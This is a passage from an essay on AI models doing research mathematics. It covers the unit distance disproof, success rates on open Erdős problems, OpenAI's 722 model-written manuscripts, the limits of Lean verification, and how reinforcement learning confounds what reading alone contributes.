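The unit distance proof mainly makes a connection, which took a good deal of laborious work to find. Its tools were decades old, and the new idea was to apply them to points in the plane in an unusual way. Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He also guesses that an expert would need much shorter hints to reach this solution than to reach Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem.

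The mathematician Terence Tao says that AI can work across many fields and problems, while human experts are better at staying with one hard problem until they understand it. Daniel Litt makes the same contrast in Alon and colleagues, writing that a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

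The boundary between connecting and constructing may not be sharp. Patel suggests that general relativity could count as a connection between special relativity and an existing kind of geometry. Construction is also harder to recognise than connection. Évariste Galois, who died in 1832, saw that the symmetries of an equation's solutions matter more than any formula for them. Reviewers rejected his papers, and mathematicians took decades to turn his notes into a usable theory. A training program that rewards correct answers would not have rewarded his best idea. But Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories and asking interesting questions soon, so this limit may not be permanent.

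### How often it works

We can learn little from a famous success about how often models fail. Wood makes this point about the unit distance result, noting that the published account leaves out all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős provides a rough success rate. In September 2026, a run with a fixed budget solved 2 of 68 open problems, or about 3%. That is impressive, because mathematicians had failed to solve any of them, but it is far below what E1 would lead one to expect of a person who had read everything.

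On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that results without them could contain errors. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but a person still has to check whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new or interesting. The ten Erdős "solutions" of 2025, for example, would have passed a check in Lean.

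Nine mathematicians studied the unit distance proof, and no one can gather a group like that for each of 722 manuscripts. If only 1% of the manuscripts were wrong, readers would not know which seven or so they were. According to The Decoder, Tao uses the term "proof indigestion" for the general problem that AI produces proofs faster than people can understand and explain them.

None of these results isolates the effect of reading, because the models had also gone through heavy reinforcement learning. Patel thinks mathematics suits that training partly because a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times. He also suspects that companies train models on problems designed to require ideas from two fields, though he admits he is guessing from outside. If so, the fairest human comparison is a well-read person who has also done an enormous number of exercises with an answer key.

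To separate the two influences, someone would have to give the unit distance problem to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and allow it many attempts and plenty of room to write. Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but only on much shorter problems.
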